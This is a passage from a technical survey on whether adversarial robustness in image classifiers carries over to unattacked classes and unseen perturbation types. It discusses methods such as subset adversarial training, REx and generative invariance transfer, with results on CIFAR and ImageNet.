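Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a model small enough to solve by hand. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one feature. When a feature is present, its value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and otherwise it is zero. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, which must be less than μ/2. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each of its two shared ones. Training maximises the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival under attack, minus a penalty λ/2 · (w₁² + w₂²) on large weights. The solution is

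$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

The extra term σ/√π appears because each of the other classes shares one feature with the correct class, and the loss counts whichever of them benefits more. Training therefore stops using the shared features once ε exceeds ½(μ − σ/√π), while w₁ stays positive for every allowed ε. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.36. Label smoothing, which assigns some probability to the other classes, raises this threshold.

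Another theorem is meant to show that the abandoned features were valuable. Raising w₂ from zero towards w₁ always improves the chance that the correct class beats any one given rival under attack. But a correct answer requires beating both rivals, and at large budgets that can become less likely. With the same μ and σ and a budget of 0.4, setting w₂ equal to w₁ raises the chance of beating one given rival from about 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to about 57%. At a budget of 0.2, equal weights raise both chances, and the chance of beating both rivals rises from 88% to 92%.

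In this model, training drops the shared features at about the budget where they stop helping. The model explains why shared features are more sensitive to the budget than class-specific ones, but the claim that real networks discard something useful depends on the experiments.

### Passing robustness on through fixed features

A more direct test keeps a robust network's features and replaces only its final layer. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, did this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They adversarially trained a network on 50 of the classes, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer on clean images of the other 50. Under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the new classifier had 15.9% robust accuracy. A new final layer for the original 50 classes,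 also trained on clean images, reached 25.2%. When the frozen features came from an ordinarily trained network, robust accuracy was zero in both cases.

Almost two thirds of the robustness therefore carried over to classes left out of the adversarial training. The fraction is approximate, because the two halves may differ in difficulty and Shafahi and colleagues report the transfer in only one direction. A different attack loss gave nearly the same result (15.3% against 25.6%). The design also rules out the shortcut from the previous section. The network learned its features without seeing the new classes, so it could not learn to treat an attack as a sign that an image did not belong to them.

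The losses were larger when the new task differed more from the old one. Features from all of CIFAR-100 gave a robust accuracy of 17.7% on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8%. With ImageNet features and a budget of 5/255, the figures were 22.7% and 53.1%.

Shafahi and colleagues also located the robustness within the network. They divided the network into 17 blocks and retrained more and more of them on clean images, starting from the output. Robustness stayed intact when they retrained only the final block, but dropped suddenly when they retrained earlier blocks too. When they retrained the whole CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty for changing its features, clean accuracy reached 89% and robust accuracy fell below 1%. A stronger penalty kept robust accuracy at 17.6%, with clean accuracy of 79%, seven points higher than clean accuracy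 with frozen features.

Nern and colleagues' theory helps explain why some new tasks inherit more robustness than others. They measure sensitivity as the average distance by which the worst attack moves the features. It can be computed from unlabeled images of the new task before training a new final layer. They tested two networks that other researchers had trained against L-infinity attacks. Sensitivity on each network's own training task was 1.0 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1.27 for the ImageNet network, but scores are comparable only within a network.

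| Frozen features from | New task | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

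Features can remain useful on unfamiliar pictures but lose all their robustness, as the ImageNet network's did on Fashion-MNIST. They supported a clean accuracy of 87%, but attacks moved them about 42 times as far as on ImageNet, and robust accuracy was zero. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ImageNet's photographs and small, low-resolution images enlarged to the same size. Shared features therefore have to stay steady on the new class's pictures for robustness to carry over. Robustness can rise or fall when the whole network is retrained instead of having its features frozen. Retraining the ImageNet network on clean Fashion-MNIST images raised robust accuracy from zero to 63.5%, whereas retraining the CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10 cut it from 42.2% to 3.9%.

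Their theorem guarantees robustness for only some of the images on which the networks are robust. With CIFAR-100 features, 42.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood the attack, but only 13.4% met the theorem's condition for guaranteed robustness. Every image that met the condition was robust.

Later theory describes cases in which robustness must carry over to a new task. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) models images as sparse mixtures of building blocks. The new task may have different labels and mixtures but must use the same blocks. If adversarial training has "purified" the network, so that each neuron responds to a single block, the network remains robust on the new task even when its final layer is trained on clean data. There is no such guarantee for a network trained on clean data from the start.

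Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a stronger result for a narrower setting. A simplified transformer trains against L2 attacks on many two-class problems, which are random rotations of one underlying problem. It then receives clean labelled examples of a new rotation and classifies attacked inputs without further training. If the transformer is deep enough, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve against such attacks as the number of examples grows. With ordinary pretraining, it cannot reach this level with any amount of data. The new problem need not share any particular input direction with the old ones. The transformer carries over a rule for discounting unreliable directions, which it identifies from the clean examples.

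Empirical evidence is more modest. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares several ImageNet models on new tasks, including some trained without labels. The models that were more robust on ImageNet generally remained more robust with a new final layer. However, this result describes only the models' ranking, which could stay the same even if they all lost most of their robustness.

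### Clean accuracy on new tasks

Researchers also use "transfer" for a different benefit of adversarial training. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) took features from ImageNet networks, trained new final layers for twelve tasks, and measured accuracy on clean images. Adversarially trained networks matched or beat ordinary ones, scoring 81.2% against 60.1% on CIFAR-100, for example. Salman and colleagues chose the best training budget for each task, which for most tasks was at most about a tenth of the best budget for CIFAR-10.

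Higher clean accuracy suggests that adversarial training produces widely useful features, but it does not show that the new classifiers withstand attacks. Clean and robust accuracy do not always rise together. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred features from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the robust features gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones (72% against 83%) but much higher robust accuracy.

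### When the perturbation changes

Shared features can explain why robustness carries over to another class, but by themselves they do not predict that it carries over to another perturbation type. Ilyas and colleagues define a robust feature relative to a set of allowed changes Δ, so a feature that is robust under one set may not be robust under another. Nern and colleagues' condition has the same limit, because a feature that barely changes under L2-bounded perturbations may still change a lot under rotation.

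Even a change of norm can make one feature more robust and another less so. In a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can shift the value of a single pixel in one colour channel by 0.5, but can shift the average of the channel's 1,024 values by only 0.5/√1,024, or about 0.016. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 can shift either by 0.031. Compared with the L2 attack, the L-infinity attack can shift the single value about one-sixteenth as far and the average twice as far. All ten classes could rely on the average equally, and its robustness to L2 attacks would still be weak evidence of its robustness to L-infinity attacks.

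Kumano's proof also depends on the perturbation type. It uses the same L2 attacker in training and testing. The set of changes within an L2 budget is a ball, which stays the same under every rotation, so one rule for discounting directions can serve all the rotated problems. The set for an L-infinity budget is a cube, which rotation tilts, so the same argument would not work.

Robustness to one type of perturbation may still partly carry over to another, since the sets of allowed perturbations can overlap and a feature can be stable under several kinds of change. For instance, a wheel's round outline looks much the same after a rotation or a slight blur. But training against L2 attacks does not particularly favor such features over those that are stable only under L2 attacks.

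## The view that transfer has to be trained for

Networks tend to learn robustness class by class when training covers the classes unevenly, and shared features carry only part of it to other classes. On a third view, these results reflect how networks are ordinarily trained more than what networks can learn. The usual loss depends only on the images in the training set. If the set contains no blurred cats, a network that would recognise a blurred cat and a network that would classify it as a truck can have the same loss. To favour the first network, training has to include either images that fill the gap or a loss term that penalises uneven performance.

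Researchers have tried both, and most of the methods improve robustness. It is less clear whether the networks generalise better or have simply trained on more of what the tests contain.

### Generating the missing variation

Zhou and colleagues, who found that networks are less steady on rare characters than on common ones, also proposed a remedy called generative invariance transfer (GIT). GIT assumes that unwanted variation is class-agnostic, meaning it affects all classes in much the same way. Dim light, for example, changes a picture of a stop sign much as it changes a picture of a speed limit sign. A model that learns the variation from common classes could then apply it to rare ones.

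They first train a generator that takes an image and returns altered versions of it. They adapt MUNIT, a network that translates images from one collection into the style of another, so that it learns the variation within a single collection. They don't give the generator the class label, because the image already shows what the object is and withholding the label encourages the generator to learn changes that work for every class.

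They then train the classifier. For each batch of training images, they

1. draw the images, sampling all classes equally often in the later stages of training;
2. pick a share of the batch, typically half;
3. replace each picked image with a generated version if its class has no more than K training examples, and keep the label;
4. update the classifier on the resulting batch.

The cutoff K protects the common classes, which already have plenty of real variation, so the generator's flaws can only lower accuracy on them. On a set of German traffic signs, removing the cutoff lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 66.2%.

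Zhou and colleagues knew of no MUNIT-like model that had learned rotation, so they tried GIT only on the characters with altered backgrounds and altered stroke thickness. Robustness to rotation carried over worst between classes in Zaidi and colleagues' experiments. GIT has therefore not been tested on the transformation for which networks seem to need it most.

On the other two, GIT made the networks steadier on rare characters. With altered stroke thickness, accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 39.5% to 49.2%. An "oracle" that applied the true transformation afresh throughout training reached 53.6%, so GIT achieved about 70% of the oracle's gain. With altered backgrounds, GIT reached 50.0%, compared with 44.2% for the oracle and 42.2% for the baseline. A generator that had learned only the background change should not beat the oracle. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator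 also learned natural variation in the original characters, in which case much of this gain has little to do with the transformation under study.

The benefit varied on more realistic data. GIT raised accuracy by about 11 points on the traffic signs, where light and weather vary a lot, and by 3 points on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. It gave no improvement on iNaturalist, which has photographs of 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues think that so many classes may require a more powerful generator that can alter a picture without changing the species it shows.

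None of these tests leaves out a combination entirely, since even the rarest character has five altered images, and none involves an attacker.

### Treating attacks as domains

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) uses attackers and changes the loss instead of the images. (This is a different Ibrahim from the one whose team varied pose and lighting.) The method borrows from domain generalisation, which trains models on data from several sources, or domains, in the hope that they will work on a new one. Each type of attack counts as a domain, and so does the same attack with a different budget.

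This treatment assumes that different attacks produce recognisably different perturbations. In a test of that assumption, a classifier trained to identify the attack behind a perturbation chose correctly among nine possibilities 45.1% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The perturbations all came from pictures of airplanes, so the result doesn't show how consistent an attack's recognisable features are across classes.

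Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), adds the variance of the losses to their average:

$$L_{\mathrm{REx}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{D\in\mathcal D}L_D+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{D\in\mathcal D}\,(L_D)$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of training attacks, L_D is the average loss under attack D, and β sets the weight of the penalty, usually 10. With β at 10, a network with a loss of 0.5 under one attack and 1.5 under another has an average loss of 1 and a variance of 0.25, so its total is 3.5. A network with a loss of 1.2 under both attacks has a worse average but no variance, so its total is 1.2. REx therefore reduces performance on easy attacks somewhat to improve it on hard ones. Ibrahim and colleagues first train without the penalty and add it once accuracy on the training attacks levels off or peaks.

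On CIFAR-10, they trained one network on clean images and three attacks: PGD with an L-infinity budget, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (which looks for a small L2 change but has no fixed budget). They compared it with a network trained on L-infinity PGD alone. They also applied the penalty to a network trained by multi-steepest descent (MSD), in which the attacker chooses each step from moves suited to the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

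The table gives accuracy in percent. In the second row, an image counts as correct only if it withstands each of four attacks that no network trained on. The last two rows are for attacks that shift an image's colours or warp it slightly.

| Test | PGD only | Three attacks | Three attacks + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Four new norm-based attacks | 28.9 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
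| Recolouring | 50.5 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Warping | 12.1 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 | 22.7 |

The second row offers little support for the view. Averaging over three attacks made the network much worse than training on PGD alone, and REx mainly reversed that loss. The four attacks are also not very new. The row mainly tests a larger budget, because the hardest attack, which alone accounts for almost the whole score in every column, is L-infinity PGD with a budget of 12/255 instead of 8/255.

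Warping and recolouring are better tests, because no network had trained on anything like them. REx beat training on PGD alone by 20 and 13 points on these attacks. These gains may overstate its robustness, because both attacks follow gradients, which a network can make uninformative without becoming more robust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite AutoAttack, part of which uses no gradients, as evidence against this explanation. The REx network did hold up against AutoAttack, scoring 43.1% at the L-infinity budget of 8/255, but the network trained on PGD alone scored 44.8%. REx has a clear advantage only on attacks for which there is no gradient-free check.

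On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained with REx withstood the new norm-based attacks on 34.6% of the images. Training on PGD alone gave 9.3%, and training on the three attacks without the REx penalty gave 3.4%. Adding the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 90%.

In preliminary experiments, REx did not help a network that had trained only on PGD, and robustness dropped when training applied only one of the attacks to each image instead of all of them. Training on the three attacks took about eight times as much computation as training on PGD attacks in three norms.

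### Learning the perturbation set from pairs

REx can only use attacks that somebody has already written down. Wong and Kolter avoid this limit by learning the perturbation set from pairs of clean and altered images. They assume that a short list of numbers z can capture the difference between the two images in a pair. The set for a clean image x is then

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

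where the generator g redraws x with the alteration that z describes. The budget ε now limits the length of z, while the pixels may change a great deal.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. An encoder looks at both images of a pair and proposes a range of values for z. A second network, the prior, proposes a range from the clean image alone. The generator tries to rebuild the altered image x̃ from x and z. Training maximises

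$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to the prior p, so that values of z sampled without seeing the altered image still produce realistic alterations. To train a robust classifier, Wong and Kolter run L2-bounded PGD on z instead of on the pixels, so the attack searches for the most damaging fog or blur that the generator can produce.

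If this objective reaches a good enough value, the set provably contains a close approximation of each real altered image and gives such images a high probability. Neither guarantee limits what else the set contains. A generator could satisfy both and still allow changes that turn a cat into something else, so judging the set's quality also requires inspecting its images.

On CIFAR-10, the generator was trained on twelve corruptions at the highest severity, and three others were held out, one each from the blur, weather and digital groups. The table shows how each kind of training performed, in percent. The last two columns give accuracy under the worst alteration in the learned set, at radii that cover half (3.9) and three quarters (10.2) of the observed corruptions.

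| Training | Clean | Three held-out corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| The twelve corruptions | 90.6 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Accuracy on the held-out corruptions rose by 21.8 points from the first row to the last. Training on the twelve corruptions accounts for 16.9 points, the generator's extra variety for 4.6, and the attacker for 0.3. The attacker makes a much larger difference in the last column, but that test uses the same learned set as the training. The held-out corruptions were also similar to some of the twelve, since each came from a group included in the generator's training.

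A second experiment used about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The generator produced plausible lighting for scenes outside its training data, which is a form of transfer, though by the generator and not by a classifier. Wong and Kolter then trained networks to label the materials in each scene. Training directly on the photographs gave 27.1% accuracy under the worst lighting, and training against attacks within the learned set raised this to 35.4%. Under ordinary changes of lighting, direct training was more accurate, at 45.2% against 41.7%.

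### Searching for unfamiliar combinations of attributes

Wong and Kolter's method requires examples of the changes it defends against. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, ask only for a list of attributes that might change, such as the size or position of an object. An image editor then alters these attributes during training. For each selected image, their method adjusts the attribute values α′ of the edited copy to minimise

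$$\ell_{\mathrm{cls}}-\beta\big(\lambda_1\|f-f'\|^2+\lambda_2\|\alpha-\alpha'\|^2\big)$$

The term ℓ_cls keeps the edited image recognisable as its original class. The rest of the objective rewards distance from the original, both in the classifier's internal features (f and f′) and in the attributes (α and α′). This is meant to produce images that differ from those in the training set but for which the same label is still correct.

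They tested this on rendered pictures of single blocks, which the network classified by colour. In one test, the training images showed small blocks at the top left, medium blocks at the top right and large blocks at the bottom right. The test images showed small blocks at the bottom right, medium blocks at the top left and large blocks at the bottom left. Accuracy was 89.9% with ordinary training and 95.2% with the new method. A rival method that alters pixels without using attributes reached 94.5%, so the search through attributes added less than a percentage point.

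Another test put all the training blocks in the northern half of the picture and all the test blocks in the southern half. The gain was larger there, from 59.9% to 69.5%, and the pixel-based alternative reached 65.5%. However, because of this split, the test measures robustness to new positions more than to new combinations.

The small and medium blocks in the first test are the closest any of these methods comes to a new combination like the blue cube, because each pairs a familiar size with a familiar position for the first time. But systematic adversarial robustness requires a new pairing of a perturbation with a class. The class here is the colour, and neither size nor position affects it.

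### Training against several perturbations at once

An attacker can also apply several changes to one image. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, train against such combinations. Their attacker changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotates the image, and adds an L-infinity perturbation. With changes A₁ to Aₙ, and an order π, the attacked image is

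$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=A_{\pi(n)}\big(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))\cdots\big)$$

An attacker can apply the six changes in 720 orders, and each change has its own strength. The worst combination is assumed to depend on both the order and the strengths, so the attacker has to optimise them together.

The strength of a perturbation is the easier part to optimize, because each of the five changes of colour and angle depends on a single number δ, such as the angle of rotation. The attacker can run PGD on δ within its allowed range.

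Order is harder because it has no gradient: one cannot move a rotation slightly earlier in a sequence. Hsiung and colleagues get round this with a table Z, in which the entry z_ij says how strongly change j belongs in position i. Every row and column adds up to 1. They then build a blurred-together version of the attack, in which each position applies a weighted mixture of all the changes:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j)$$

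The loss on the final mixture does have a gradient with respect to Z. The attacker follows this gradient to raise the loss, rescales the rows and columns of Z until each sums to 1 again, and uses a standard assignment algorithm to turn Z into a definite order. It then optimises the strengths in that order.

Generalised adversarial training (GAT) trains a classifier on the resulting images. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that already resisted L-infinity attacks. They compared three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The scores are percentages, and the attacker chooses the order of the perturbations.

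| Training | Clean | Five changes without the L-infinity attack | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| GAT | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks roughly halved robustness to the changes in colour and angle. Robustness also fell on ImageNet, from 20.6% to 9.0%. Training against one perturbation type can therefore damage robustness to another, which supports the claim that broader robustness needs its own training objective. GAT reached 38.9% on ImageNet, and 11.8% with all six changes.

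Learning the order of the changes helped the attack more than it helped training. Against all six changes, the L-infinity-trained network was 10.8% accurate when the order was random and 3.7% accurate when the attacker chose it. Training GAT with random orders instead of learned ones lowered its accuracy against the stronger attacker only from 21.8% to 18.8%, and cut training time from about 28 hours to 16.

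These results show that a network can learn to resist combined changes, but not whether it can resist combinations absent from training. GAT applied all six changes to every class during training. Tests with fewer changes don't introduce new combinations either, because setting a change's strength to zero in effect leaves it out. A test of generalisation would have to exclude some pairing from training, for example by never rotating an image whose hue had changed, and then attack with that pairing.

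### Adapting to new attacks over time

More recent work often accepts that some attacks will be unforeseen. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a system already in use when somebody publishes a new type of attack. They set a looser limit on the loss during a grace period after the attack appears, and a stricter one afterwards. The looser limit requires only partial transfer to the new attack, and further training then has to bring the loss within the stricter limit.

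The further training is short, at 10 passes through the data after an initial 100, but training on a new attack tends to erase robustness to old ones. To counter this, Dai and colleagues build on Nern and colleagues' theorem about how far attacks move a network's features. Let d₁(x) be the largest distance by which one attack can move the network's raw output scores for an image x, and let d₂(x) be the same distance for a second attack. The gap between the network's losses under the two attacks satisfies

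$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

with high probability, where M depends on the loss function and D shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be close. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the largest movement that the current training attack can cause.

The bound is weaker than it seems for an attack that nobody has seen yet, because the penalty directly reduces movement only under the known attack. Movement under the unseen attack can stay as large as before. In the experiments, the penalty seems to reduce movement under unseen attacks too, at least in part. A network trained on L2 attacks alone resisted warping better with the penalty than without it. When L2, warping and recolouring attacks were introduced one after another, the penalty raised the share of images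 that withstood all three by 5.48%. Across more than 100 combinations of attacks, random noise could replace the penalty during initial training and took less compute, but the later updates needed the full penalty to keep robustness to earlier attacks.

*Generalist++* (2025) instead merges several learners, each trained on its own task, into one. The merged network was more robust to unseen corruptions of CIFAR images than a network given standard adversarial training, though this test did not include adversarial attacks.

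### Coverage or generalisation

Critics can object that most of these methods work by widening what training covers. GIT adds varied images of rare classes to the training set, Wong and Kolter add corruptions, and GAT trains on every change that appears in its tests. Gokhale and colleagues say their goal is wider coverage of the attribute space. A network that learned each combination separately would also improve if it were trained on more combinations.

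Some of the results fit this objection. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, most of the gain on held-out corruptions came from training on related ones. Zhou and colleagues compared GIT with RandAugment, a fixed set of hand-designed distortions that can be applied to every class. With the ordinary loss, RandAugment did better on unbalanced versions of both CIFAR-10 (78.8% against 77.3%) and CIFAR-100 (45.5% against 42.7%). GIT did better only with a loss designed for unbalanced data. Training on a broad range of distortions seems to account for much of the gain, whether or not a model has learned the variation from other classes.

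One reply is that the generator producing the extra images has generalised across classes, even if the classifier has not. When GIT's generator varies the background of a character with five training examples, it applies what it learned mainly from other characters. A designer who wants a robust system may not care which of the two generalised. This also answers the worry about effort, since nobody has to collect altered images for each class separately. However, the reply works only for changes that a generator can learn. So far these do not include rotation, and L2-bounded attacks have no fixed appearance to learn because they depend on the current classifier.

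Methods that change the loss offer a better reply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts adding artificial training data with imposing invariance as a hard constraint. REx and the penalty from Dai and colleagues are softer versions of such a constraint. Ibrahim and colleagues trained one network with REx and one without, and accuracy under warping was 31.8% with REx and 4.0% without it. Extra perturbation types cannot explain that difference, because both networks trained on the same three types of attack.

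But this evidence covers only new perturbations, since training paired every class with every training attack. It doesn't show that the same penalty would help when a pairing of class and perturbation is missing. If blur appears in training only on ships and trucks, a model can lower its loss on blurred images by treating blur as a sign of those classes, without raising its loss on other images. REx compares average losses between perturbation types, so it cannot detect this shortcut, and may even favor it if blur was the hardest type. Adding generated images of blurred cats to the training set would expose the shortcut, but blurred cats would then no longer be an unseen combination to test.

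## Does robustness reach classes that were never attacked?

Robustness partly carries over to classes that were never attacked. When Losch and colleagues attacked a single CIFAR-10 class during training, the other nine classes reached an average robust accuracy of 17% to 38%, depending on which class they attacked. A network trained without attacks has practically no robust accuracy, and full adversarial training gives about 69%. How much robustness carries over also depends on the attack budget and on how heavily the loss weights the attacked images.

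### Subset adversarial training

The method divides the training set into two parts, A and B. The network trains on both, but the attacker alters only the images in A:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,w_A\,\mathbf 1_{(x,y)\in A}\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;w_B\,\mathbf 1_{(x,y)\in B}\,L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the image belongs to the named part and 0 otherwise, so each image contributes either an attacked loss or a clean one. The weights w_A and w_B are both 1 unless stated otherwise. Losch and colleagues fix A before training starts, so the network never trains on an attacked image from B. Earlier methods that save computation by attacking fewer images don't guarantee this, because they reselect the images during training and could eventually attack any of them.

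The experiments use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 contains the images from 200 ImageNet classes, which cover the breadth of the original but leave out near-duplicates such as similar breeds of dog. The L2 budget is 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 3.0 on ImageNet-200, whose images are larger.

Losch and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, which makes it less likely that the scores on B are inflated because the attack missed adversarial images. They ran it on a tenth of the test images after each drop in the learning rate, kept the most robust version of the network, and took the final score from the other nine tenths. They therefore used attacked images of the B classes to choose between a few saved versions of the network, but not to train any of them.

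### Attacking one class of CIFAR-10

Losch and colleagues trained ten networks, each with attacks on a different class, which makes up 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for six of these networks on seven of the classes, with the attacked class in parentheses. The last column averages all nine classes not attacked during that network's training.

| Attacked class | Plane | Car | Truck | Horse | Bird | Dog | Cat | Other nine |
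|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 41 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 28 | 25 | (50) | 37.8 |
| Dog | 34 | 55 | 54 | 49 | 28 | (61) | 11 | 34.9 |
| Bird | 33 | 57 | 56 | 45 | (80) | 24 | 12 | 34.3 |
| Horse | 31 | 55 | 47 | (89) | 17 | 22 | 6 | 27.3 |
| Truck | 33 | 35 | (92) | 37 | 15 | 18 | 3 | 21.9 |
| Car | 28 | (94) | 35 | 32 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 17.1 |
| All ten | (77) | (85) | (81) | (79) | (53) | (53) | (41) | – |

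Attacking cats protected the other classes the most, and attacking cars protected them the least. The last column slightly exaggerates the difference, because the other nine classes include the easy cars when cats are attacked and the difficult cats when cars are attacked. On the eight classes other than cats and cars, attacking cats still gave 35% on average and attacking cars 19%.

Robustness on a never-attacked class depends even more on which class it is. Depending on which class the trainer attacked, never-attacked cars scored between 35% and 62%, and never-attacked cats between 3% and 12%. Cats are also the least robust class under full adversarial training, but they score about half as high as cars in that setting, compared with about an eighth as high on average when never attacked.

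Cars and trucks protect each other less than any other class protects either of them. Trucks score 35% when cars are the class attacked in training, compared with 53% when cats are. Cars score 35% when trucks are attacked and at least 55% when any other class is. If robustness carried over mainly through shared features such as wheels, these two classes should protect each other best. One possible reason they don't is that a network trained to recognise attacked cars may mistake an attacked truck for a car. Such a bias towards the attacked class would also help explain why that class always scores higher than under full adversarial training (80% against 53% for birds).

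Attacking an animal protects nearly every other class better than attacking a vehicle does. Cats, for example, score 6–12% when another animal is attacked and 3–5% when a vehicle is. Averaged over all the pairs in the full table, attacking an animal gives other animals 23% and vehicles 44%, while attacking a vehicle gives animals 14% and other vehicles 38%. The advantage of attacking an animal is therefore about 9 points for animals and 6 for vehicles, so similarity between classes could explain only about 3 points. Three points matter more for animals because their scores are lower, so similarity may have a real effect on them, but it is small compared with the general advantage of attacking animals.

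### Difficult classes protect the others more

Losch and colleagues trace that advantage to difficulty. They measure how difficult an image is by the entropy of an ordinary network's answers, averaged over the M epochs of its training:

$$H(x)=-\frac1M\sum_{e=1}^{M}\sum_{i}p_{e,i}(x)\,\log p_{e,i}(x)$$

Here p_{e,i}(x) is the probability the network assigns to class i after epoch e. Entropy is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one class, and log 2, about 0.69, when it splits the probability evenly between two. A class's difficulty is the average over its training images. Because the network never trained on attacks, the measure can't simply reflect robustness.

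From hardest to easiest, the CIFAR-10 classes are cat, dog, bird, deer, plane, frog, horse, ship, truck and car. Ranking them by how much they protect the other nine gives the same order, except that plane moves from fifth to seventh.

Classes with higher entropy also gave more protection when they came from outside the dataset. Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, built from one of the 20 broad groups in CIFAR-100, and attacked only that class during training. They repeated this for every group. The rodent group gave the most protection, with 33.3% robust accuracy on the original ten classes, although it has only 2,500 images.

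They then attacked more classes at a time, choosing the hardest first, the easiest first or a random set. The never-attacked classes gained robustness on all three datasets, however many classes were attacked. On CIFAR-10, attacking the hardest two, four or six classes gave higher robust accuracy over the whole test set than attacking a random set of the same size. With eight classes, the two strategies did equally well.

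On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, choosing which classes to attack by difficulty helped little. Random selection did about as well over the whole test set, and the gap between hardest-first and easiest-first was small on ImageNet-200. The never-attacked classes still scored best when the hardest classes were attacked first, but this comparison is biased toward hardest-first. That strategy leaves the easy classes unattacked, so the never-attacked classes would score better even if choosing hard classes made no difference to transfer. On CIFAR-10 under full adversarial training, for example, the remaining six classes average 80% when the hardest four are removed and 60% when the easiest four are removed.

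Losch and colleagues separated robustness from ordinary accuracy by repeating the comparison using only images that each network classified correctly before the attack. The differences between the strategies remained. This check does not remove the imbalance in B, because correctly classified cats may still be easier to attack than correctly classified cars.

The larger datasets also show that the advantage of animals on CIFAR-10 does not hold in general. On ImageNet-200, the hardest classes include spatulas, shovels and syringes, and the easiest include flamingos and monarch butterflies. Losch and colleagues suggest that household objects may be hard to tell apart because their pictures often include people.

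### Budget and choice of loss

Transfer falls steeply as the attacker's budget grows. The table shows the percentage-point gain in robust accuracy on the nine never-attacked CIFAR-10 classes, with the same L2 budget in training and testing.

| Attacked class | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58.0 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Deer | 59.0 | 34.2 | 8.4 |
| Dog | 35.6 | 34.9 | 14.1 |
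| Car | 27.6 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| Average of all ten | 39.6 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

Some decline is expected, because larger attacks are harder to resist even for classes attacked during training. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024), Losch conjectures that each feature also becomes more specific to one class as the attack budget grows, and so less useful to the others. Wei and colleagues found that networks share fewer features at larger budgets, which fits the conjecture, though they attacked every class.

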